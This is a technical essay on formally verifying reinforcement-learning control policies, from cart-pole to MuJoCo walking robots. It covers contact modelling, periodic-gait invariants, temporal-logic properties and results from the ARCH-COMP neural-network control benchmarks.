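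A finite verification problem can still be very large. Schilling and colleagues show that verifying decision-tree policies over a bounded horizon is PSPACE-complete, which computer scientists believe is harder than NP-complete. Their proof uses horizons that grow exponentially with the size of the problem, so it doesn't rule out verifying 200 steps of cart-pole.

### Dynamics in a form that solvers accept

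*Piecewise-linear dynamics* are the most convenient because an SMT solver can reason about linear inequalities exactly. Switching between rules does not in itself prevent this. Toy Pong switches rules when the ball bounces, and a car under adaptive cruise control switches between modes. Schilling and Zimmermann give the car as an example of dynamics that such exact methods can handle.

*Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) compares the two main ways to verify such a system with a solver. The first is to write the whole run as a single formula, with a copy of the policy for every step, as Bastani and colleagues did for the 40 steps of toy Pong. This adds no error between steps, but the formula grows with the horizon. The second is to compute a set that encloses the reachable states every few steps and restart from that set. Each query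 is then small, but the error from including unreachable states in one set carries over into the next.

*Polynomial dynamics* allow sum-of-squares proofs, like the one for cart-pole stability. Such a proof has no time limit and doesn't follow trajectories. The optimiser has to fill in a matrix with one row for each product of state variables up to half the degree of the condition. A condition of degree 6 in n variables needs (n+3)(n+2)(n+1)/6 rows, which is 35 for cart-pole, 1,330 for the half-cheetah's 18 variables and 19,600 for the humanoid's 47. This growth is polynomial and far slower than a grid's, but the humanoid's symmetric matrix would still have about 192 million unknown entries. Failure to find a proof is also inconclusive, because some polynomials that are never negative are not sums of squares.

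The equations of a jointed robot contain sines and cosines, which are not polynomials. A Taylor approximation replaces them with polynomials but introduces an error. Treating sin θ and cos θ as two variables constrained by sin²θ + cos²θ = 1 avoids this error but adds a variable for every angle.

*Smooth dynamics with known derivatives* let a verifier replace the equations with a simpler approximation on a small region and bound the error. For example, the error from replacing sin θ with θ is at most |θ|³/6, which is 0.0015 at cart-pole's limit of 12° and about 0.00002 at 0.05 radians. More generally, halving the width of a region cuts the error of a linear approximation to about a quarter. Contact introduces kinks and jumps. If the region contains a kink, halving its width only halves the error, and if it contains a jump, the error doesn't shrink at all.

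The equations of the quadrotor that Schilling and colleagues verified make proof easier than its six state variables suggest. The policy sets the pitch, roll and thrust directly, and these stay fixed between decisions, so the drone's acceleration is constant in each interval. The six variables form three pairs of position and velocity, and only the policy links one pair to another. If the policy controlled the four motors instead, the drone would also have to tilt its body before it could change direction, and its equations would be much harder to work with.

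### How fast the cases multiply

Having *few state variables* matters most to methods that divide the state space into cells. With ten cells per variable, cart-pole has 10⁴ cells and the half-cheetah has 10¹⁸. At a billion cells per second, one pass over the half-cheetah's grid would take about 32 years. Ten cells per variable is also coarse, since each cell on cart-pole would span 2.4° of pole angle.

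| Task | State variables | Grid cells, 10 per variable | Sum-of-squares rows, degree 6 | Action combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 4 | 10⁴ | 35 | 2 |
| Hopper | 12 | 10¹² | 455 | 27 |
| Half-cheetah | 18 | 10¹⁸ | 1,330 | 729 |
| Humanoid | 47 | 10⁴⁷ | 19,600 | about 129 million |

*The action counts for the three robots assume that each joint has only three torque levels: full one way, zero and full the other way.*

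These grids cover the whole state space, but a verifier rarely needs all of it. If it starts from a small set and follows only the states reachable from it, the computation needed to move one box or zonotope forward grows polynomially with the number of variables. The growth becomes exponential again when the verifier has to split the starting set into many pieces to keep the error down.

A proof can also leave out some variables. In cart-pole, the pole's motion doesn't depend on the cart's position or velocity, and the five-node tree uses neither. Schilling and colleagues therefore needed only the pole's angle and angular velocity for their unlimited-time proof, which reduced four dimensions to two. Because that proof leaves out the cart's position, it doesn't establish that the cart stays on the track. On flat ground, a proof about a running robot can similarly leave out its forward position,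 but that removes only one of 18 variables.

With *few discrete actions*, the verifier has to analyze the dynamics in only a few cases, one for each action. Cart-pole has two pushes, so there are two cases. With 17 joints, there are too many combinations of actions to check unless the reachable set involves only a few of them. But discrete actions can also split the reachable set. Schilling and colleagues point out that a neural network with continuous outputs usually gives similar actions in similar states, which keeps the set together, whereas a decision tree can give opposite actions on either side of a threshold.

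*A short horizon* limits how often this splitting can happen. A tree with L leaves can split each set into up to L pieces at every step, giving up to Lᵀ pieces after T steps. The cart-pole tree, with three leaves, could produce 59,049 pieces in ten steps and about 10⁹⁵ in 200. The half-cheetah tree, with 4,879 leaves, could produce about 24 million in two steps.

Real counts are much lower, because a small set usually lies within one or two leaves, and leaves with the same action don't require a split. The verifier can also discard sets that lie inside others, and divide the starting states so that each piece crosses a threshold all at once. These reductions depend on using the tree's structure. When Schilling and colleagues gave their cart-pole problem to JuliaReach, a general tool for systems that switch between rules, it completed the first four of 25 control periods in 22 seconds but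 got stuck in the fifth, when the reachable set first had to split.

Contact multiplies the cases in the same way. A robot with k possible contact points has up to 2ᵏ on-off patterns at each step. If each of a runner's two feet can touch the ground at the heel and the toe, there are 16 patterns, and ten steps allow up to 16¹⁰, or about 10¹², sequences. Counting sliding and sticking separately gives 81 patterns instead of 16. Again, most of these never occur. A foot half a metre up can't land in the next hundredth of a second, and a small set of similar states usually has a single pattern. Branching happens mostly around the landing and take-off in each stride, when some states in the set have a foot on the ground and others don't.

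### A closed loop that pulls trajectories together

Many of these costs shrink if the policy makes nearby trajectories converge. Suppose that each step multiplies the distance between two trajectories by c, and that the verifier's enclosure adds an error of δ. The total error then follows

e(t+1) = c · e(t) + δ.

At each step, the error bound is multiplied by a factor c and then increased by δ. If c = 0.9 and δ = 0.001, the error never exceeds δ/(1 − c) = 0.01, so a longer horizon takes more time to verify but doesn't reduce precision. If c = 1.1, the bound grows to about 138 after 100 steps with the same δ, and the enclosure is useless long before that. Contraction, meaning c < 1, also helps with proofs over unlimited time, because a set that keeps shrinking can end up inside one that the verifier has already explored.

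A policy that chooses between two fixed pushes does not contract near its thresholds. If two almost identical cart-pole states lie on opposite sides of a threshold, the opposite pushes leave their angular velocities almost 0.6 radians per second apart after one step. Policies with continuous actions have a better chance of contracting, although contact can still separate two trajectories when a foot lands slightly earlier in one than in the other.

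### How MuJoCo computes contact

For a robot with joint positions q and velocities v, MuJoCo's *Computation* page gives the equation of motion as

M v̇ + c = τ + Jᵀλ.

Here M is the robot's inertia matrix in its current pose, v̇ is the acceleration, and c includes gravity and the other forces that depend on position and motion. The applied forces τ include the policy's torques. The contact forces are λ, and J relates movement at the joints to movement at the contact points. Once λ is known, inverting M gives the acceleration. This part of the dynamics is smooth, though its formulas are long.

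The engine finds λ by solving an optimisation problem. Without friction, and in a slightly simplified notation, it minimises

½ λᵀ(A + R)λ + λᵀ(b − d), with every λᵢ ≥ 0,

because the ground can push but not pull. The matrix A = J M⁻¹ Jᵀ gives the effect of contact forces on the acceleration at the contact points. The vector b is the acceleration that those points would have with no contact force, and d is the acceleration that would correct the contact, for example by pushing a sunken foot back out. R penalises large forces and makes the contact soft. As *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains, R also makes the problem strictly convex, so there is exactly one solution even when several contacts share the same load. Friction adds limits on the sideways forces.

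With a single contact, the solution is short:

λ = max(0, (d − b) / (A + R)).

For a block of mass m that has just come to rest on the floor, A = 1/m, b = −g and d = 0, so the force is mg/(1 + mR). A rigid floor, with R = 0, would carry the full weight mg at once. The soft floor carries slightly less at first, so the block sinks, which increases d until the force reaches mg. According to *Contact Models in Robotics* (2023), MuJoCo sets R to a small fraction of the diagonal of A. If that fraction were 5%, the floor would initially carry about 95% of the weight.

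This formula is a ReLU, so one contact would add no more branching than one more unit in the network. Several contacts on a moving body are harder. A force on one foot changes the acceleration at the other, so the forces have to be found together. Each on-off pattern of contacts gives a separate linear system, and which pattern applies depends on the solution. The entries of A also change with the pose, through sines and cosines and the inverse of M. MuJoCo therefore has no single formula for the next state and runs an iterative solver until the answer is good enough. The *Computation* page reports that, for typical robots, the result of ten sweeps of one such method is practically indistinguishable from the true minimum. That is accurate enough for simulation, but a proof about the running code would need a guaranteed limit on the remaining error.

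MuJoCo's developers chose this design because it is easy to compute. Common models of hard contact with friction lead to NP-hard problems, and the engine avoids them by allowing small violations of the rule that a contact force vanishes as soon as the bodies move apart. But the problem is convex only in λ, with the state fixed. A verifier needs the forces for every state in a set, and the solution changes nonlinearly and switches between patterns as the state varies, so the convexity that makes each simulation step fast is of little help in a proof.

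The soft contact model also affects what a proof would establish. *Contact Models in Robotics* notes that MuJoCo's formulation can't represent fully hard contacts and relaxes the usual law of friction. A theorem about a simulated robot would therefore describe one that sinks slightly into the surfaces it touches and slides slightly against them.

### Public, differentiable equations

MuJoCo's equations are public, and researchers routinely compute derivatives of the simulation, so a verifier should arguably be able to use both.

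Public equations make it possible to write the contact problem as constraints without solving it first. In the frictionless case, with w = (A + R)λ + b − d, the solution is the λ for which every contact satisfies

λᵢ ≥ 0, wᵢ ≥ 0 and λᵢwᵢ = 0.

Each contact then becomes an either-or choice, which SMT and mixed-integer solvers are built to handle. The remaining difficulty is that A, b and d depend nonlinearly on the state, and this dependence has to be encoded for every contact at every integration step. An exact encoding of this idealised model therefore exists in principle, but it is an open question whether a solver could finish with it.

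Derivatives are of limited use in a proof because a derivative describes the slope at one state, while a proof needs a bound over a region. *Whole-Body Model-Predictive Control of Legged Robots with MuJoCo* (2025) says that soft contact offers smooth derivatives in theory, but that MuJoCo did not yet provide analytical ones. The paper estimates them with finite differences, (f(x + ε) − f(x))/ε, which requires one extra simulation per dimension. These estimates are good enough for planning a movement, but they have no bound on their error.

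*Differentiable Physics Simulations with Contacts* (2022) describes a more exact method, which differentiates through the solution of the optimisation problem itself. Even an exact derivative is local, though. In the single-contact formula, the slope of the force is zero until the contact starts to push and steep immediately after, so the steep slope can't be predicted from the derivative just before that point.

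A verifier would need guaranteed bounds on the slope over whole regions, including regions where a foot may or may not be touching the ground. The complexity results do not rule out such bounds for a particular robot. The bounds would be loosest around landing and take-off, and over a long run those errors would carry over from one stride to the next.

### The domains compared

The table compares the games and machines by the features that affect verification. Aircraft collision avoidance refers to ACAS Xu, a common test problem in which neural networks advise an aircraft how to turn when another comes near. The advice depends on the distance and direction to the other aircraft, its relative heading and the speeds of both aircraft.

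| Domain | State size | Type of dynamics | Contact | Usable model for a closed-loop proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy Pong | 5 | piecewise linear | bounces with a simple exact rule | yes, exact |
| Atari Pong | 128 bytes of console memory | a game program | bounces inside the program | the program runs, but Bastani and colleagues had no equations for it |
| Cart-pole | 4 | smooth, with sines and cosines | none | yes, a few lines of algebra |
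| Aircraft collision avoidance | 5, plus the previous advice | smooth, with sines and cosines | none | yes, given an assumption about how the other aircraft flies |
| Quadrotor (the version verified by Schilling and colleagues) | 6 | constant acceleration between decisions | none | yes, simple equations |
| Hopper | 12 | smooth between contacts, with forces from an optimisation | one foot | public simulator, but no closed-form rule |
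| Half-cheetah | 18 | as for the hopper | two feet, and other body parts in a fall | as for the hopper |
| Humanoid | 47 (46 independent) | as for the hopper, in three dimensions | two feet, and other body parts in a fall | as for the hopper |

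## How the properties to be proved change from cart-pole to walking robots

A NeurIPS 2018 reviewer of the VIPER paper asked how complex its properties would be on MuJoCo tasks. The formulas barely grow. "The hopper never falls" takes about as many symbols as "the pole never falls". But proving either one for unlimited time requires a set of states that the closed loop never leaves or always returns to. This set is much harder to describe and check for a robot that hops or runs.

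### Writing the properties down

The cart-pole property of Bastani and colleagues is

if s(0) ∈ [−0.05, 0.05]⁴, then |θ(t)| ≤ θₘₐₓ for every t ≥ 0.

The paper's formula has "and" in place of "if … then", but with "and", any start outside the box would count as a counterexample. In the walking-robot version that Bastani and colleagues had in mind, the proof would only need to show that the robot doesn't fall. Speed is the goal of training, and proving that a policy runs as fast as possible would require comparing it with every other policy.

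For the hopper, the limits that end an episode in Gymnasium supply a definition of falling. With z for the height of the torso in metres and θ for its tilt in radians, the property for every start in the task's box is

z(t) > 0.7 and |θ(t)| < 0.2 for t = 1, …, 1,000.

Gymnasium also ends the episode if a joint angle or a velocity leaves the range from −100 to 100, which adds nine conditions of the same simple form.

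A hopper that stands still satisfies all of this. To require forward motion as well, one could add

x(t + 125) − x(t) ≥ 1 for t = 125, …, 875,

where x is the distance travelled. Since 125 steps last one second, the robot would have to cover at least a metre in any one-second stretch after the first second.

The half-cheetah task has no such limits to reuse because, according to Gymnasium, it never terminates. In *Handling Time Limits*, the Farama Foundation, which maintains Gymnasium, distinguishes termination, where the robot reaches an end state such as a fall, from truncation, where time runs out. Half-cheetah episodes end only by truncation, so "the policy never reaches a failed state" is true of every half-cheetah policy, including one that makes the robot slide along on its back.

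The Farama Foundation also publishes recorded half-cheetah runs, and its page *medium v0* describes the policy behind one set as "never falling over". That is a reasonable description of what someone saw, but a verifier needs a number. One choice would be

|θ(t)| ≤ 1 and x(t + 20) − x(t) ≥ 2,

which keeps the body within about 57° of level and requires 2 metres of progress per second. Whoever picks these numbers also decides what the theorem is worth. A tighter limit on θ might rule out good gaits, and a looser one might allow a robot that has nearly tipped over. The unbounded starting velocities need a cut-off too. Cutting all nine off at four standard deviations leaves out about 0.06% of starts.

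For the humanoid, a more demanding property is staying up while something pushes it. Let d(t) be a push on the torso during step t, so that the closed loop becomes

s(t+1) = f(s(t), π(s(t)), d(t)), with ‖d(t)‖ ≤ D.

With the height limits from Gymnasium, the property is 1.0 ≤ z(t) ≤ 2.0 for every start in the box, every step up to T and every sequence of pushes no larger than D. A humanoid bent far forward might still pass, so one could also limit its tilt. In terms of MuJoCo's four orientation numbers (w, x, y, z), whose squares add up to 1, the torso is within 30° of vertical exactly when

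1 − 2(x² + y²) ≥ cos 30° ≈ 0.87,

with x and y here standing for two of those four numbers.

The condition on pushes is short, but it makes the proof much larger. The push at each step has three components, so a 1,000-step episode adds 3,000 unknowns to the 47 that describe the start. The condition also allows a steady push of size D for all 15 seconds. If the intended test is an occasional shove, the property must also limit how long each push lasts.

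Changing the robot often changes only the thresholds in the properties to be proved. In a tutorial on loading other robots into its environments, the Farama Foundation advises users to set the allowed torso height to suit the robot, and uses 0.48 to 0.68 metres for the four-legged ANYmal.

### From a resting point to a repeating gait

Bastani and colleagues note that their property for the moving cart can't be a stability property, because the cart never comes to rest. The same is true of any running robot. It has no single state to converge to, so the kind of Lyapunov function used for balancing, which decreases towards one state, doesn't apply.

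It can converge to a cycle instead. Both Gymnasium and MushroomRL, another library of reinforcement-learning tasks, trace the hopper to control research on periodic tasks. Leaving out the distance travelled, an ideal hopper would pass through the same loop of states on every hop. Such a loop is a periodic orbit, here called O. The distance from a state s to the orbit is the distance to its nearest point:

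dist(s, O) = min { ‖s − p‖ : p in O }.

The orbit is *orbitally stable* if trajectories that start close to it stay close. For a gait one usually wants asymptotic orbital stability, which also requires dist(s(t), O) to go to zero. Neither property depends on timing. Two hoppers that follow the same orbit half a hop apart never synchronize, but both are hopping correctly. Contraction metrics, which the survey by Manganaris and colleagues lists among the certificate functions, prove convergence to a reference trajectory, including its timing, which is more than a hopper needs to stay up.

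The usual tool for studying an orbit is the *Poincaré map*. Instead of following the whole motion, one looks at the robot once per cycle, for example at the top of each hop, when the torso stops rising and starts to fall. Let p(k) be the state at the top of hop k. The Poincaré map P gives the state at the top of the next hop:

p(k+1) = P(p(k)).

A periodic gait is a state p* that the map leaves unchanged, so P(p*) = p*. The map turns the question about an orbit back into one about a resting point. For small deviations,

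p(k+1) − p* ≈ J (p(k) − p*),

where J is the matrix of derivatives of P at p*. If every eigenvalue of J has an absolute value below 1, small deviations die out and the orbit is stable.

Suppose, as a made-up one-variable example, that the height in metres at the top of each hop follows h(k+1) = 0.6 h(k) + 0.56. A hop of 1.4 metres is then followed by another of the same height. After a hop of 1.5 metres, the next two reach 1.46 and 1.436 metres, and after five more hops in total the excess over 1.4 metres has fallen from 10 centimetres to less than 1.

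The eigenvalue test covers only deviations that are small enough, without giving their size. It also assumes that P has derivatives at p*, which can fail if the heel and toe land at exactly the same moment, because a tiny change then decides which lands first. To prove something about a definite range of states, one needs a set A around p* that the map sends into itself:

P(A) ⊆ A.

This is an inductive invariant, with the state sampled once per hop. The formula is short, but P includes everything that happens between one hop and the next. If a hop lasts 0.4 seconds, evaluating P once requires computing 50 policy decisions and 200 internal simulator steps, including a landing and a take-off.

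Observing the robot's state once per cycle also removes only a few dimensions. For the hopper, leaving out the distance travelled and fixing the moment of observation reduces the state from twelve variables to ten.

| Task | Property | What the motion settles into | Variables that the invariant must limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, balancing | limit on the pole's angle | a resting point | 4 |
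| Hopper | limits on height and tilt | a repeating hop | 10 |
| Half-cheetah | limits on tilt and speed, chosen by the user | a repeating stride | 16 |
| Humanoid, with pushes | limit on height for all allowed pushes | a band around a repeating stride | 43 |

*For the robots, the last column counts variables at one chosen moment in each cycle, without horizontal position.*

A safety proof can use any invariant set that excludes falls, even if the robot moves irregularly inside it. It doesn't require an orbit, which mainly helps in deciding where to look for an invariant. A proof over a fixed number of steps needs no invariant, but the verifier has to track the reachable set through every hop.

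### Working through one hop

As on cart-pole, the set of all states within the failure limits isn't an invariant. A torso tilted by 0.19 radians and turning outwards at 2 radians per second will be past the 0.2 limit after one step. The hopper's invariant has to relate the tilt to the position of the leg as well as to the tilt's rate of change.

A more promising plan is to choose a set A of states around the top of a good hop and prove that the hopper always returns to it. The proof for toy Pong had this form, with the upper half of the screen as A.

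1. *Getting started.* From every standing start in the box, the robot reaches A without falling. This part has a fixed, short horizon.
2. *Falling.* With the foot off the ground, gravity alone determines the path of the robot's centre of mass. The policy can only move the joints, so the set has to guarantee that the leg is in the right place before the foot lands.
3. *Landing.* States that start together in A land at different times. If the foot's clearance at the top of the hop is between 9 and 11 centimetres, a simple free-fall calculation gives landing times between 0.135 and 0.150 seconds. For almost two control steps, the set contains some states with the foot on the ground and some with it in the air, and the verifier has to handle both.
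4. *Pushing off.* The torso gets lowest while the foot is on the ground, so the 0.7-metre limit matters most here. The foot can touch with its heel, its toe or both, and every contact pattern that occurs needs its own analysis.
5. *Returning.* After take-off, every state has to rise to the top of a new hop and be inside A again.

Since step 5 ends where step 2 begins, the argument repeats for any number of hops. It proves both that the torso stays up and that the robot keeps hopping.

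The alternative is an invariant that holds at every time step rather than once per hop. It needs one set of states for flight and another for each contact pattern. The verifier has to show that at each time step the state either stays in its current set or moves into the right part of another. This avoids analyzing a whole hop at once, but someone has to find sets that meet this condition, including at every change of contact.

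In MuJoCo, the policy acts every 0.008 seconds, and a hop need not last a whole number of these steps, so the simulated hopper may never return to exactly the same state. This complicates both plans, but a proof can still work if its target is a set A of some width rather than an exact orbit.

Pushes also prevent the humanoid from repeating its gait exactly. But if each stride shrinks deviations from the gait by a fixed factor, the deviations stay bounded, as a verifier's errors do under contraction. The humanoid then stays within a band around its gait, and the proof has to show that no state in the band is a fall. Stronger pushes widen the band, and if they are strong enough, the band will include a fall.

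### Tasks with several stages

"Never fall" is a single condition that must hold at every step. Other tasks have stages, such as reaching a goal and then keeping clear of an obstacle. Temporal logics express these stages with a few extra symbols.

*Linear temporal logic* (LTL) combines yes-or-no statements about the state with operators for time. The main ones are □ ("always"), ◇ ("eventually") and U ("until"). The task above becomes

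◇ goal ∧ □ (goal ⇒ □ ¬obstacle).

One property requires that the robot eventually reaches the goal and that, after any visit to the goal, it never touches the obstacle. The shorter formula ◇ (goal ∧ □ ¬obstacle) is weaker. A robot would satisfy it even if it reached the goal, hit the obstacle, then returned to the goal and avoided the obstacle from then on. Neither property forbids hitting the obstacle before first reaching the goal.

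*Signal temporal logic* (STL) adds numerical thresholds and time limits. For the hopper, one could require

□₍₀,₇.₅₎ ( |θ| > 0.1 ⇒ ◇₍₀,₀.₅₎ |θ| < 0.05 ),

where the subscripts are intervals in seconds. Whenever the torso tilts by more than 0.1 radians in the first 7.5 seconds, it has to be back within 0.05 at some point in the next half-second.

STL also gives each trajectory a score, called its robustness, which is positive if the trajectory satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it. This is different from the local robustness of a policy. For "the torso stays above 0.7 metres", the score is the lowest torso height minus 0.7, so a run whose lowest height is 0.82 metres scores 0.12. "Always" takes the lowest score over an interval and "eventually" takes the highest.

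Verifiers differ in how much of these logics they accept. Manganaris and colleagues divide them into three groups:

- Methods that replace the system with a finite set of discrete states accept the widest range of temporal properties, including "visit both offices again and again". The survey's main example is a simulated two-dimensional drone with linear dynamics. The number of discrete states tends to explode on larger systems.
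- Reachability methods mostly handle reaching a goal while avoiding unsafe states.
- Certificate functions handle staying inside a set and converging to a state or trajectory.

Reachability tools usually work forwards from the starting states. *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, 2026) combines forward and backward analysis, because the weaknesses of forward analysis often get worse when it is used alone. For the hopper, a backward analysis would start from the fallen states and search for all the states that lead to them.

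Some tools have extended reachability to temporal logic. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to the Verification of Temporal Logic Properties* (Hashemi, Hoxha and colleagues, 2023) builds a neural network that maps a starting state to the STL score of the resulting trajectory. This works because ReLUs can compute the maxima and minima in the score, for example through max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b). An ordinary network verifier can then check whether any starting state gives a negative score. The drawback is that the network is large, because it has to represent the whole trajectory.

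*StarV* (Tran, Choi and colleagues) avoids building this network by computing the reachable sets first and then evaluating the temporal formula on them. It can also calculate the probability that a system satisfies the formula when the system's uncertainties follow a truncated normal distribution. The examples include adaptive cruise control and emergency braking. StarV also checked temporal properties of linear systems with up to 10,000 dimensions, far more than the humanoid has. But its method for neural controllers requires linear dynamics, so extending it to a hopper's nonlinear dynamics would be harder than handling the temporal formula.

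### Reward, local robustness and the real robot

Although the reward favours staying up, a policy can score well and still fall, so safety needs a separate property. The hopper gets 1 point for each step within the limits, plus its forward speed in metres per second, minus a tiny penalty for large torques. At 3 metres per second, it earns about 4 points per step and reaches Gymnasium's reward threshold of 3,800 after 950 steps. It could then fall in the last 0.4 seconds of every episode. A hopper that stands still for the whole episode satisfies the safety property but scores only about 1,000.

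The half-cheetah's reward is even less informative about falling. If episodes had the usual 1,000 steps, the VIPER tree's score of 4,014 implies an average speed of at least 4 metres per second, but it does not show which way up the robot was.

One can turn a reward into a property by requiring at least a certain total reward from every starting state. With a large enough penalty for falling, this would imply that the robot never falls. But the verifier would still have to rule out every fall, and also track the running total.

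Local robustness, unlike reward, is a proper mathematical property, and researchers can check it for MuJoCo policies without modelling contact. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) calls this general type of check open-loop verification because it covers the network's output for a set of inputs rather than what the machine does next.

A simple bound shows what is missing. Let e(t) be the distance between two trajectories. Suppose the dynamics multiply a difference in state by at most L when the action is the same, and turn a difference in action into at most M times that difference in the next state. If robustness guarantees that the action changes by at most K times the difference in state, then

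e(t+1) ≤ (L + MK) · e(t).

Local robustness gives only K. With L = 1.02, the bound on a difference still grows about sevenfold in 100 steps, or 0.8 seconds of hopping, even for a perfectly robust policy with K = 0. To keep the robot up, the policy has to correct deviations. The bound ignores these corrections, but a useful closed-loop proof has to account for them.

Open-loop checks are still useful because they provide one of the two parts of a closed-loop proof, a guaranteed range of actions. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* divides the state space into cells, uses a network verifier to find every action the policy might take in each cell, and passes those actions to a model of the dynamics.

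The hardest objection to answer is that a proof about a simulator isn't a proof about a robot. Even the step from a model to a simulator needs care. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) start from a symbolic model of highway driving with a guarantee that the car never collides, however long it drives. They then ask what this implies for a concrete neural controller, and treat the gap between model and simulator separately. For a walking robot, MuJoCo's soft contacts add a further gap between simulated and real contact with the floor.

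Bounded disturbances are a partial answer. Instead of assuming that the simulator is exact, the proof allows an error w(t) at every step:

s(t+1) = f(s(t), π(s(t))) + w(t), with ‖w(t)‖ ≤ W.

If the real robot's behaviour always stays within this margin, the theorem applies to the robot too. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, one of the methods in the survey by Manganaris and colleagues, likewise treats disturbances as an opponent that always makes the most harmful choice. Its standard form solves an equation on a grid, and the computation required grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Versions that approximate the solution with a neural network scale better, but the approximation needs its own proof.

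Contact makes it hard to choose W. If a foot coming down at 1.4 metres per second lands one time step earlier than the simulator predicts, the predicted velocity is briefly wrong by about that much. A single W large enough to cover this error at every time step would probably allow disturbances that no policy could survive. It may work better to model the uncertainty at its source, for example by letting the ground height vary by a centimetre, which shifts the landing by about 7 milliseconds. Friction and the masses of the robot's parts can vary in the same way.

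Engineers have to set these margins from measurements on the real robot, and measurements can't rule out larger errors. A proof that accounts for disturbances therefore depends on an assumption about the hardware, but engineers can test that assumption directly.

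## What verification tools achieve on shared benchmarks

Every year since 2019, developers of closed-loop verifiers have run their tools on a common set of problems in a competition at ARCH, a workshop on verifying continuous and hybrid systems. In one category, a neural network controls a machine whose motion follows differential equations. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff et al., 2025) gives results for five tools on 12 benchmarks, and *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding et al., 2026) covers four of those tools on the same 12.

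Each benchmark fixes the network, the equations, the set of initial states, the time horizon and the property, so a positive result proves the property for the whole closed loop. All the tools run on the same server, so their run times are roughly comparable, although some are written in faster programming languages.

### Enclosing one control step

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *POLAR-Express*, describe the loop that most of these tools follow:

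1. Start with a set that contains every allowed starting state.
2. Bound the actions that the network can choose for the states in this set.
3. Enclose every state the machine can pass through while it holds one of those actions until the next decision.
4. Take the set of possible states at the end of the control step and return to step 2.

Step 2 uses *bound propagation*, which computes limits on the network's output layer by layer. A made-up controller with a single ReLU shows how it works. Suppose that the state x lies between −1 and 3 and that the next state is

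x′ = x − 0.5 ReLU(x).

The crudest method bounds the two terms separately. The ReLU's output lies between 0 and 3, so the method bounds x′ between −1 − 1.5 = −2.5 and 3 − 0 = 3. But no starting value of x gives −2.5, because x would have to be −1 in the first term and 3 in the second. The true range is −1 to 1.5.

A better method encloses the ReLU between two lines and keeps x as a symbol. For x between −1 and 3,

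x ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ 0.75x + 0.75,

where the upper line joins the ReLU's values at the two ends of the range. Substituting these lines into the equation for x′ gives

0.625x − 0.375 ≤ x′ ≤ 0.5x.

The left side has a minimum of −1 at x = −1, and the right side has a maximum of 1.5 at x = 3. The bounds are exact in this example because the x in the controller can cancel against the x in the dynamics. In a real network, the gaps between the lines add up from layer to layer.

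CROWN-Reach and immrax use CROWN, an algorithm of this kind. The other three tools pass shapes through the network instead of pairs of lines. JuliaReach uses zonotopes, CORA uses a curved version called polynomial zonotopes, and NNV uses star sets, which are defined by linear inequalities.

Step 3 has to deal with the differential equation. In the single-pendulum benchmark, the equation is

θ″ = 2 sin θ + 8T,

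where θ is the angle from upright in radians and T is the torque, which the network updates every 0.05 seconds. The starting angle θ₀ lies between 1 and 1.175, and the starting angular velocity ω₀ between 0 and 0.2. Suppose that bound propagation has limited the first torque to between −0.5 and −0.4. The angle stays between 0.99 and 1.19 during the step, so the angular acceleration lies between about −2.33 and −1.34. Half the acceleration times 0.05² then gives its effect on the angle:

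θ(0.05) = θ₀ + 0.05ω₀ + r, with r between −0.0030 and −0.0016.

This is a simple *Taylor model*, a polynomial plus an interval guaranteed to contain the polynomial's error. The polynomial describes how the final angle depends on the start, and only r is uncertain. A higher-degree polynomial makes r smaller but takes longer to compute.

Wang and colleagues divide the tools into two groups. Tools in the first group mainly pass a set of states from each step to the next and lose most of the information about which start led to which state. Tools in the second pass a formula that still refers to the original start. The formulas work better for large start sets, nonlinear dynamics and long horizons, but they take more computation. In Wang and colleagues' tests, their own tool, POLAR-Express, which is in the second group, was faster and more precise than six alternatives, including versions of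 CORA, JuliaReach and NNV. It wasn't entered in the 2025 or 2026 competition, so it hasn't been compared with the newer versions on the shared server.

### How small excesses accumulate

Each time the crude calculation for the one-ReLU controller is repeated, the upper limit stays at 3 and the lower limit falls by 1.5. After ten steps, the calculated range is −16 to 3, much wider than the true range of −1 to 0.003.

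The same thing happens when a tool encloses a tilted set in an upright box. One of the ARCH benchmarks, TORA, is a cart on a spring with a rotating weight inside it. Ignoring the small effect of the weight, the cart's position and velocity move around a circle at one radian per second. The starts form a square 0.1 units wide, which simply rotates without changing size. If the tool draws a new upright box after each turn of φ radians, for turns up to a right angle, the width grows by the factor

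cos φ + sin φ.

One TORA controller acts once a second, which makes the factor 1.38. After 12 steps the box is almost 5 units wide, but the cart has to stay in a region 4 units wide. The proof therefore fails, even though the real system's states have not spread out.

Drawing boxes more often makes this worse. If the tool drew a new box every 0.1 seconds, each would be only 1.095 times as wide as the last, but there would be ten times as many, and after the same 12 seconds the box would be more than 5,000 units wide.

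Zonotopes and Taylor models can enclose a rotating set without this growth, which is why modern tools can verify the TORA benchmark. Manganaris and colleagues report that earlier closed-loop tools often had large over-approximation errors. The newer shapes still overestimate the reachable set to some extent, because nonlinear equations bend the set and the network's bounds are never perfectly tight. JuliaReach could verify this TORA controller only after splitting the initial states into 240 boxes and analysing each one separately.

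### The 12 benchmarks

The table shows the 2025 results, the most recent ones that include all five tools. A time means that the tool proved the property, "refuted" means that it found a violation, and "undecided" means that it could do neither. A dash means that the report lists no result. The table omits immrax because it solves a slightly different problem.

| Benchmark | State variables | Hidden layers × units | Control steps | Property | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | NNV |
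|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pendulum | 2 | not stated | 20 | angle within limits from 0.5 s to 1 s | 3.8 s | 0.6 s | 11 s | 99 s |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 3, plus the previous advice | 5 × 20, nine networks | 10 | stay over 100 ft above or below the other aircraft | depends on the start | depends on the start | depends on the start | depends on the start |
| TORA, ReLU controller | 4 | 3, width not stated | 20 | stay in a box | 9.7 s | 2.8 s | 232 s | 25 s |
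| TORA, tanh and sigmoid controllers | 4 | 3 × 20 | 10 | reach a target | 3.2 s and 6.0 s | 7.5 s and 5.3 s | 0.4 s and 0.5 s | 64 s and 118 s |
| Unicycle | 4 | 1 × 500 | 50 | reach a target | 8.1 s | 10 s | 16 s | undecided |
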